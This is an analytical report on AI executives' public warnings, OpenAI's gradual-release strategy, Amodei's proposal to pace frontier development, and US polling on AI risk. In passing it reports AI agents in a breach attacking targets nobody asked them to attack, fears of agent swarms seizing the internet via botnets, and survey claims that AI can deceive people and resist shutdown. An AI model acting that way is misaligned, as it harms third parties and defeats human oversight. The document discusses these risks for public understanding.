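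Amodei is harder to rule out as a source of public fear, because he had been warning about AI's effect on jobs since 2025. Platformer identifies the fear that AI will eliminate or change people's jobs as one of the main reasons for opposition to data centers. People may have picked up that fear from Amodei or from their own employers, and nobody has separated the two influences.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says that sensational voices in 2023 and 2024 used language reminiscent of religion and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He thinks this made a backlash against concern about AI risk inevitable, and that by 2025 politicians were thinking mostly about AI's opportunities. Huang fears that alarm makes people reject the technology, while Amodei fears that exaggerated alarm makes them reject the warnings. Both could happen, among different people or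 at different times.

Calling the backlash harmful also assumes that the fear is excessive. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, delayed data centers may be a minor harm by comparison, and public alarm may be sensible. Someone who thinks the chance is close to zero will see the same delays as pure loss. We can therefore judge the effects of the warnings without knowing the speakers' motives, but we still have to ask whether the speakers are right.

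### Predictions about investors, polls and company language

If warnings are a sales pitch, we should expect executives to warn most loudly when they are raising money, and a company's value to rise after a striking warning when there is no other news. Anthropic's shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on their first day, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026), but that can't settle the matter because the buyers also knew how fast its revenue was growing. If the warnings are aimed at regulatory capture, we should expect the company to back rules that cost small rivals more than they cost the company, and to lose interest in rules that exempt those rivals.

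If warnings cause the backlash, polls should show hostility rising soon after prominent warnings, and rising most among people who heard them. Opponents of data centers would talk more about lost jobs or uncontrollable AI than about electricity bills. If people who have never heard a warning from an AI executive dislike AI just as much, Amodei's crisis of trust is the better explanation. The backlash would hurt investors by blocking construction, so companies that need new data centers should lose value as local opposition spreads. Executives who accept Huang's argument will probably talk less about danger and more about cures and productivity, as Amodei and Altman have already begun to do when discussing jobs.

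## The companies' own account: open warnings and gradual release

OpenAI and Anthropic say they have stated the dangers of AI openly for years, and that people learn about AI best by using systems that improve gradually. They also think the world is safer with careful companies at the frontier.

### Warnings in the companies' own words

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, written in the early days of ChatGPT, OpenAI noted that some people in the field consider the risks of AGI fictitious, but promised to "operate as if these risks are existential". OpenAI later predicted in *How we think about safety and alignment* that the world after AGI would probably differ more from today's world than today's does from that of the 1500s, and it expected the change to begin within a few years.

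Dario Amodei has become more outspoken over time. In a 2025 interview for Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, he said that as powerful systems came closer he wanted to speak "more forcefully, more publicly". In January 2026 he wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that society can supervise AI companies better if they share detailed analyses of the risks, which gives him a reason to publish such statements.

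Anyone who looked for these warnings could have found them. But most people who open ChatGPT to draft a letter will never read a policy essay by OpenAI, and the company plans to reach them through the product itself.

### How gradual release is meant to teach

OpenAI calls its step-by-step release of stronger systems "iterative deployment". People try a new system and find out what it does well and badly. Employers and lawmakers respond with new working habits and rules. Meanwhile, the company sees how people misuse the system and where it fails, and uses this to make the next, stronger one safer.

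OpenAI wanted gradual release to let people work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low", and to avoid having only one chance to get things right. A school that catches pupils handing in chatbot essays, for example, can change its exams before a much better chatbot arrives, instead of having to solve every problem in the same term. OpenAI distrusted planning without experience because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong.

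OpenAI also argues for wide access. Its *Built for broad benefit* compares AI to the car, which became broadly beneficial only because societies built protections such as seatbelts around it.

OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, so it practised for that moment by treating weak models as if they were dangerous, which is why it initially held back GPT-2. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a long series of systems and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI accepts that this conclusion depends on how people expect AI to develop. Those who expected a sudden jump thought the release of ChatGPT was bad for safety, while those who expected steady progress saw it as a chance to learn.

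OpenAI's own forecasts describe less steady progress than gradual release requires. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it said that even a transition that started slowly would probably go "pretty quickly in the final stages". *AI progress and recommendations* describes two schools of thought, only one of which holds that society will have a chance to adapt to AI, as it did to the printing press and the internet. If progress speeds up near the end, people will have the least time to adjust between the most important releases.

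### What OpenAI says it has learned

Altman has become much more open to slowing AI development. In 2023 he criticised an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, saying it missed most of the technical nuance. In a June 2026 post, he and OpenAI's chief researcher, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international body that could slow frontier development when needed. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* pointed out that this was in tension with another goal in the same post, to build an automated AI researcher. In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast that progress might have to slow so that society could prepare, according to Inc. Russia.

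Altman said the Hugging Face breach that July struck him more sharply than any earlier incident. In September he wrote that the industry's older safety frameworks had focused on releasing finished models and paid less attention to their development. OpenAI now prepares a "safety case", a reasoned argument that the work is safe enough, before any training run it expects to make a model considerably more capable. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* describes the change.

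This lesson shows a gap in iterative deployment. The breach happened during an internal test, and the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful research prototype. The public could not have learned what that prototype could do through ordinary use of ChatGPT.

On November 30, 2026, four years after ChatGPT's launch, Altman and Greg Brockman set out a new position in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They still think building smarter AI is imperative, but they want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI promised to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, even though this is commercially sensitive. It also said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*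 (2026). Altman has said it would be "very bad" if companies and the world treated the next four years like the last four (Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*).

### The case for careful companies at the frontier

Amodei argues that if careful people refuse to build powerful AI, others will build it, possibly an authoritarian state. He also believes the odds of disaster depend on how developers train and test their models and on whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong.

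A careful company could therefore make its own models safer and put pressure on its rivals. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". When a recruit says she chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks her to tell the companies she turned down. After a few candidates do so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

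Amodei admits to "a real tension" in being ahead, because a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic's example draws other companies into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible. He considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's best practices are woefully inadequate. He adds that a company can still influence its rivals from second place, which Amodei concedes.

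The argument works only if Anthropic has improved its rivals' safety more than it has sped them up. Amodei's recruiting stories are evidence that rivals copy good practices, but they don't show how much faster the rivals have gone. METR's finding that Anthropic's own progress had nearly doubled in speed shows that this effect may be large. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it believed AI could not be built safely.

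### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

By September 2026 Amodei had decided that careful building was not enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: recursive self-improvement was starting and had sped up progress since about that summer, and the agents in the Hugging Face breach had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

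He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous ones from them. He compared studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models, he wrote, are good enough to learn from, and an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps:

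1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access much like an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Banking has a precedent, since some supervisors work inside the banks they oversee.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
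3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that everybody complies.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders see what the company is doing but doesn't set a maximum speed. Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. He wanted companies to start setting voluntary standards while legislators worked on laws, and he wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that it could not overtake the United States during a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November he went further and proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He wrote that Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators.

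He repeated the message to investors on November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. At the Nasdaq opening bell, he said the company would pace both training and release, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* also quotes him as saying that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure. In the same speech he named misuse, economic disruption and loss of control as dangers, which suggests that the company was not trying to hide these risks from shareholders.

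It's less clear how much slower Anthropic will go. Amodei told CNBC that AI's help was like having a car that could do 200 miles per hour after years of driving at 60, and suggested driving at 90 and using the rest of the gain to build models properly (Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026)). The numbers were only an illustration, but a 50% increase in speed fits his statement that progress will still seem fast. He also promised to make Anthropic incredibly successful and defended about $900 billion of spending commitments on AI infrastructure as affordable, as 정 (2026), in *앤트로픽 "AI 개발·배포 속도 조절하면서 성공하겠다*, reported. Commitments of that size give the company a strong reason to keep selling better models.

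### Who agreed and who did not

Altman agreed with Amodei within days and said OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists Demis Hassabis as another supporter. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing".

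Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would defeat much of the purpose of iterative deployment, because the public would keep using older systems while the companies' internal models moved further ahead.

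Altman differs from Anthropic over access. He told Politico that he would not restrict people's access to AI even if doing so were guaranteed to prevent large-scale hacking and fraud, because he expects the benefits to far outweigh the harms. He made an exception for catastrophic risks, such as a serious loss of control, which he called unacceptable. He was equally opposed to a single laboratory deciding who may use the most powerful models, according to UNIAN's *Глава OpenAI розповів, чим світу доведеться пожертвувати заради переваг ШІ*.

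Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Without governments, the third step cannot happen and the second will be difficult. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, had already dismissed Anthropic's June call for an option to slow down. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, he said he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed and that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown.

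### Whether use teaches people what is coming

Both the company and the public are supposed to learn from iterative deployment. This is easier to believe of the company, which can study misuse and failures across a huge number of conversations and change the next model accordingly. A user sees only her own conversations. She may learn that a chatbot writes good emails and sometimes invents facts, but she can infer little from this about what a swarm of agents might do two years later, or how fast AI research is moving inside a laboratory.

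Altman recently called the ChatGPT of 2022 a "bumbling preview", according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Someone who tried it then, found it unreliable and never went back would have drawn a reasonable conclusion that is now badly out of date. If Amodei's comparison with bacteria is right, the models of 2023 could teach experts little about the dangers of later ones, and they can't have taught ordinary users much more. OpenAI warns its researchers that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive for future systems".

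Still, using AI probably does teach people something about where the technology is heading. Anyone who has used each new version since 2022 has watched it improve, and may take a forecast of further progress more seriously than someone who has only read about it. OpenAI's reason for expecting the public to learn from use is plausible, but neither *Planning for AGI and beyond* nor *How we think about safety and alignment* presents a survey or an experiment on what users learn.

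Institutions must also be able to use the time that gradual release gives them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares politics to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. A legislature that slow could still be debating its response to one model when companies release the next.

### Who decides whether the public is ready

OpenAI promised early on to change its plans if the harms of release began to outweigh the benefits, for example because releases were helping malicious people or speeding up an unsafe race. It gave no threshold and would judge for itself when that had happened. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* remarked that learning from release "aligns well with their commercial strategy". A company that earns money from each release will find it easier to believe that the public is ready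 for the next, though that doesn't make the theory wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared OpenAI's promises to an imaginary ExxonMobil statement pledging to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost". This shows that commercial pressure doesn't always stop a company from holding back, although OpenAI paused only after serious incidents.

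Karpf (2026) raises the same problem about Anthropic in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei offered to help set the pace. Embedded evaluators partly address this problem, because they can tell outsiders whether a company keeps its promises. But in Amodei's description, they check and report, while the company still decides when to release a model.

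### What the account predicts

If the companies' account is right, investors, customers and voters should all hear warnings of similar strength. A prospectus can be more technical than a speech, but it should not make the same danger sound much smaller. The warnings should also get stronger as the systems become more capable, as Amodei said his would, whether or not the company is raising money.

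Regular users should also understand the stakes better than people who rarely use AI. Knowing how to write a good prompt wouldn't count as this kind of understanding. Comparing users with non-users could mislead, because people who already follow AI are more likely to use it. It would be better to survey the same people before they start using AI and again a year or two later.

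## What the public knows and believes about advanced AI

In a poll of 1,202 US adults conducted between September 24 and 27, 2026, 73 percent were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38 percent were very concerned, 35 percent were somewhat concerned, and 11 percent were not concerned at all. Some critics say that most people outside the AI industry behave as though the chance of catastrophe were close to zero, but if they do, it isn't because they have never worried about it.

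That question measures how worried people are. Other surveys measure how likely people think a disaster is, what they know about today's systems and how soon they expect much stronger ones. The surveys below are all American, so they provide little evidence about opinion in Europe or Asia.

Polls also differ in how they find respondents. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, pay for the AP-NORC polls. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) describes a panel of randomly chosen households, which recruiters contact by mail, email, phone or in person. Polls of online volunteers are cheaper, but they can miss people who seldom go online, who have probably had less contact with AI than most.

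### How many people expect extinction

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent could reasonably be very concerned about it, just as a homeowner can worry about fire without expecting one. Fewer people give an alarming answer when pollsters ask how large the risk is. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults between October 9 and 13, 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

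The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from September 13 to 15, within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's call for slower development. Respondents could choose among several levels of risk: 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one, according to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Politico added these groups together and reported that 63 percent of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day, a figure quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

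In a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument around the start of June, 27 percent said human extinction from AI was likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). They presumably meant a better than even chance, so around a quarter of voters may be more pessimistic than Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance at no more than 20 percent. The "moderate" answers are harder to interpret, since one person may mean 1 percent and another 30.

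Fear of this kind also predates the events of 2026. In May 2023, 61 percent of Americans believed AI could threaten civilization, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). That question was too different from Politico's for the two results to show a trend. But the result suggests that many people shocked by Coxon's posts had met the idea before. Perhaps they were surprised that people who build AI take it seriously too.

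### The harms people consider more likely

Extinction ranked last among the risks reported from the ABC News poll. Seventy-three percent of respondents saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 percent that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62 percent that people would become unable to make their own decisions without it. Fifty-four percent saw a high risk of economic inequality.

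When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people which concerned them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Hubinger's main fear, superintelligence arising from self-improvement, belongs in the second group. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

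AP-NORC questioned 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, according to TRT Haber's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 64'ü yapay zekanın çok hızlı geliştiğini düşünüyor*, a Turkish report on the poll. About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose biggest concern is that self-driving trucks will take jobs, including his own. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which robots come back and kill everybody, and said he could do nothing to control where AI goes.

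Many people expect AI to be worse for the country than for themselves, so they can consider it bad for America and still use it. In the ABC News poll, 57 percent said AI was bad for society, but only 49 percent said it was bad for them personally. The difference is larger for jobs. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an earlier release with almost the same title as the September one, covers 1,397 adults surveyed in March. In it, 70 percent thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, but only 30 percent of employed people were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete.

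People are much more hopeful about medicine. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed Americans twice in 2026 and asked about AI's likely effect over ten years in 13 areas. In its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), medical research was the only area with more optimists than pessimists, by 57 percent to 16. For personal privacy, 6 percent expected a positive effect and 69 percent a negative one. If executives respond to the backlash by talking more about cures, as Jensen Huang would presumably like, they will be repeating what most people already believe about AI and medical research.

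### What people have heard

Nearly everybody has heard of AI, and familiarity is still growing. In Ipsos polls (2026), the share of Americans who said they were very or somewhat familiar with the concept rose from 72 percent in November 2025 to 79 percent in April 2026. In the summer, 76 percent told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 53 percent of those who had not used AI in the past month.

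The companies' warnings also reached a large audience. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports on an online Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, eight days after Amodei published his essay. About 69 percent said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. The true share may be smaller, because people tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news.

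Hearing a lot about AI doesn't make people feel well informed. In a March Quinnipiac University poll, 14 percent of respondents thought they knew a great deal about AI and 31 percent thought they knew a good amount. Another 19 percent said they knew hardly anything, including half of those born before 1946.

### What people know about today's systems

Most people know that chatbots make mistakes. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults online in October 2025. They found that 74 percent agreed an AI might be wrong even when it gives a definitive answer, and 53 percent had seen one give a wrong answer that sounded real. About two-thirds rejected the idea that an AI connected to the internet never makes things up. Only 47 percent had heard that AI can "hallucinate", the usual word for making things up, and 40 percent said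 they knew what people mean by it. The University of Wisconsin–Madison supported the work with money from the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation, the John Templeton Foundation and the Morgridge Institute for Research.

In the same survey, 42 percent of respondents agreed that generative AI systems, which produce text, images or music, "can only do what humans tell them to do". A third disagreed and a quarter took no side. The 42 percent were right in the sense that an ordinary chatbot does nothing until somebody types a question. But the Hugging Face breach nine months later was a good reason to doubt that AI never goes beyond its instructions, and some people who believed this may have changed their minds.

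*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) used stories instead of general statements. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, gave each of 960 Americans a story about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. In one, the user wants to cook for a friend with a nut allergy, and Waso suggests a recipe that contains nuts. In another, a bored user asks for fun places nearby, and Waso gives out a real person's address, email and phone number. Each story illustrates one or more of 12 ways such systems fail, and eight experts checked that the stories fit the failures.

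The participants were widely aware of failures they could see in the chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that begin with a developer's design and release choices, such as collecting data it shouldn't have used. The study recruited people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, so they probably know more about computers than the average American. Other people are probably even less aware of the failures that begin with the developer.

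This supports one objection to OpenAI's theory of gradual release, which is that using a chatbot teaches people little about what happens inside the company. The study covered everyday chatbots, though, and didn't test whether people understand the danger of losing control of AI.

### Whether people who know more worry more

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence, sponsored a survey of 2,000 adults conducted between September 29 and October 5, 2025. It included 16 questions about what AI can already do. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the presentation of the results by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, reports that 24 percent of people got at least 12 right, 61 percent got between 8 and 11, and 15 percent got 7 or fewer. Many people knew that AI can translate correctly and can't run a successful company. Just under half knew that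 it can deceive people, and fewer knew that it can act to prevent its own shutdown.

The people with the best scores were the most worried. Among them, 79 percent called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of those with the lowest scores. We should expect this pattern if companies understate the stakes.

But the design of the test may partly explain this result. To get full marks, a respondent had to believe that AI can already deceive people and resist being shut down, and anyone who believes this has more reason to be afraid. Someone who thinks the laboratory evidence for such behavior is overblown would lose marks for disagreeing with the sponsor. High scorers were also more likely to have been to college, which may affect their answers in other ways.

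The March Quinnipiac University Poll avoids the first problem because it asked people how much they knew about AI. Half of those who said they knew a great deal were very concerned about it, compared with 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything. Those who claimed to know a great deal were also the most likely to be very excited about AI, though they may be wrong about how much they know.

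Frequent users of AI are less pessimistic about it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29 percent of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States, compared with 54 percent of people who hadn't used it in the past month. In 2025 Gallup asked whether AI was just the latest in a long line of technologies that people would learn to use, or something very different that threatened to harm them. According to BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025), 71 percent of people who used generative AI daily said AI was just the latest technology, compared with 35 percent of people who never used it.

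This doesn't show that experience corrects needless fear, since people who like AI are more likely to use it in the first place. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, the best scorers used AI about as often as everybody else. Thirty-nine percent of daily users supported unrestricted development, the same share as among the lowest scorers. So did 52 percent of people who said they worked in AI or machine learning. That group may have been very small, but its answers show that the frightened researchers at Anthropic don't speak for everyone who works with AI.

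Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people in both of its surveys, so it could check whether those who started using AI in between changed their views. The surveys were only four months apart, though, which is a short time for views to change.

### How big a change people expect, and how soon

In the Gallup survey, 56 percent of adults thought AI would have a greater impact on society than the internet. That is a large claim, but much weaker than saying AI will matter as much as the industrial revolution. Forty-nine percent called AI one more technology to get used to, and the same share called it a new kind of threat.

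Many people think very powerful AI will arrive soon. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49 percent of respondents expected expert-level AI within two years, or by about autumn 2027. The survey defined this as AI that can pursue complex goals on its own and match skilled human experts at a wide range of tasks, which is close to AGI. The same share expected superhuman AI, or roughly superintelligence, within five years. These dates are close to those of people like Coxon, who spoke of the end of the decade, and far from the slow change that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

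However, the survey first described both kinds of AI and named companies building them. Before answering about superhuman AI, people read that many AI researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The answer options also started with "already exists", so some of the 49 percent may have thought that today's chatbots qualified.

Three weeks later a YouGov poll for Yahoo gave a very different impression. According to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things*, 61 percent of its 1,770 respondents thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 67 percent thought that superhuman AI would be developed. Yet 63 percent in the Yahoo poll also thought AI would probably become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. The two Yahoo figures add up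 to 124 percent, so at least 24 percent of respondents must have said both things. An AI might escape control without being cleverer than people in every way, but it's more likely that these respondents had never tried to combine their answers into one forecast.

Most Americans have heard that AI might be catastrophic, and many believe it. It is less clear whether they realize that such claims are about the coming years. The Future of Life Institute told survey respondents what AI companies are trying to build before asking them about it, so its survey can't show whether people already knew.

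The table shows the main results. "Belief" here includes worries and judgements as well as forecasts, though people can worry about things they think are unlikely.

| Sponsor | Dates and sample | Result | Level | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | Sept. 24–27, 2026; 1,202 adults | 73% concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Belief | Quinnipiac University Poll |
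| Quinnipiac University | Same poll | 74% have little or no trust in leaders of AI companies | Belief | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| AP and NORC | Sept. 24–28, 2026; 2,140 adults | 64% think AI is developing too fast | Belief | Los Angeles Times |
| ABC News and The Washington Post | Oct. 9–13, 2026; 2,545 adults | 33% see a high risk of human extinction | Belief | The Pulse of NH |
| Politico | Sept. 13–15, 2026; 2,064 adults | 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | Belief | Blaze Media |
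| Reuters | Four days to Sept. 20, 2026; 1,277 adults | 69% followed news of AI companies calling for a slowdown | Awareness | The Straits Times |
| University of Pennsylvania | June 16–July 19, 2026; 1,320 adults | 76% have heard at least a moderate amount about AI | Awareness | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison and foundations | Oct. 7–16, 2025; 2,519 adults | 47% have heard that AI can "hallucinate" | Awareness | Eom and colleagues |
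| University of Wisconsin–Madison and foundations | Same survey | 42% think generative AI can only do what humans tell it to do | Belief | Eom and colleagues |
| Future of Life Institute | Sept. 29–Oct. 5, 2025; 2,000 adults | 49% expect expert-level AI within two years | Belief | Future of Life Institute |
| Yahoo | Oct. 23–27, 2025; 1,770 adults | 61% think AI will probably never surpass human intelligence | Belief | Android Central |

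### Whether opinion is getting worse

The share of people who said AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026, when asked in the same words both times (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Some of the increase probably came from people making up their minds, because the share with no opinion fell from 18 to 11 percent. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 to 70 percent.

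The share of people who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 percent that year, so wider use didn't prevent opinion from becoming more negative.

By late September 2026, after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, the share expecting more harm was 53 percent, slightly lower than in March. This is some evidence against the idea that the latest warnings from insiders turned people against AI, since we might have expected the share to jump if they had. But the question is about daily life, and a person could become much more afraid of extinction without changing her answer. The result is also weaker evidence about older warnings, because Amodei had been warning about jobs since 2025, when the earlier increase was under way.

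Opposition to data centers grew between Annenberg's two surveys, the first in February and March and the second in June and July, but pessimism about AI did not noticeably increase. The share of people who opposed new data centers in their own area rose from 49 to 61 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for that change is 7 to 17 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States went from 42 to 39 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance.

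That counts against Gavin Baker's claim that Amodei's warnings contributed to the backlash, because warnings about AI should make people gloomier about AI itself. More local concerns fit the evidence better. In the March Quinnipiac poll, 72 percent of people who opposed a data center in their community gave electricity costs as a reason, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. But these were the only three reasons listed, so someone who opposed a data center because she feared superintelligence could not give that as her reason.

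Two other poll series show rising worry. In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 63 percent were extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years earlier. Reuters/Ipsos found that the share of adults who think AI is having a negative impact on society rose from 36 percent in August 2026 to 39 percent in September, the highest since it first asked the question in March. With around 1,300 respondents, though, a three-point rise in a month could easily be chance.

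### Trust in the leaders of AI companies

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 45 percent said they had no trust at all in them, 29 percent said "not so much," 21 percent said they had some, and 3 percent said they had a lot.

Most people think these leaders are at least partly sincere about the benefits of AI. In a CBS News (2026) poll in May, respondents said yes or no to several possible aims of AI companies. Some 78 percent thought the companies were trying to give themselves more power, and the same share thought they were trying to replace human workers. But 71 percent also thought they were trying to make scientific and medical advances, and 68 percent to make tasks easier. Many people must therefore believe that the companies want both to advance science and medicine and to replace workers, which is close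 to what some of the companies say themselves.

In Quinnipiac's poll, 73 percent worried about human survival and 74 percent distrusted AI leaders, so at least 47 percent did both. Those people may believe the companies' warnings but doubt that the companies' leaders will act responsibly, or they may have formed their fears without listening to executives. Distrust might also lead some people to dismiss the warnings as marketing, as David Sacks and other critics do.

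Most people don't want AI companies to supervise themselves. In the same poll, 86 percent supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. Given four options on the pace of AI, 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent chose to slow down. Reuters/Ipsos found that 73 percent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society.

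People who know less about AI are more likely to want AI companies to decide how it is developed, at least as measured by a Future of Life Institute survey. Asked who should decide whether and how to develop expert-level and superhuman AI, respondents who scored highest on knowledge of AI favored international scientific organizations, while the first choice of those who scored lowest was the technology companies developing it.

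## How firmly the public holds these beliefs

Someone who tells a pollster that AI might wipe out humanity may have worried about it for months or may never have considered it before being asked. Both answers count the same in the poll. Researchers can learn more by measuring the issue's salience, meaning how people rank it against other issues.

In The Argument's poll of registered voters, from around the start of June 2026, 27 percent thought human extinction from AI was likely, but Jain reported that only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. A full 25 percent of all voters thought extinction was likely and did not put AI in their top two.

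Only about 2 percent of voters both expected AI to end humanity and put it in their top two priorities. That is roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else. Rounding makes these fractions imprecise, but expecting extinction seems to have made little difference to whether a voter prioritized AI. Most of the 6 percent who put AI in their top two had not called extinction likely, so they probably cared about it for other reasons, such as jobs.

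### What voters cared about in November 2026

Five months later, pollsters asked midterm voters what had decided their votes. About 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). In *The Receipts*, Xu, Tang and Smedley (2026) let 3,000 voters choose five issues each, and 60 percent chose inflation and the cost of living, 39 percent jobs and the economy, and 30 percent immigration.

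Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican research firm Cygnal, said that AI was "literally the bottom option", at 1 percent, among the things that drove people's votes in the firm's poll (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). We can't treat this as a fall from The Argument's 6 percent, because the two polls asked different questions.

An NBC News exit poll gives almost the opposite impression. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 23 percent of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) took its headline from similar exit polling. However, NBC asked about data centers by name, and a voter can call many issues major, while in Cygnal's poll AI competed with other issues. Someone can also object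 to a nearby data center without having any opinion about AI.

In 40 of 41 local ballot contests over data centers, the side opposed to development won. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped construction. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little partisan difference in how these areas voted. Places that hold such votes probably have more opposition than average, but the opposition there was clearly firm enough to affect how people voted.

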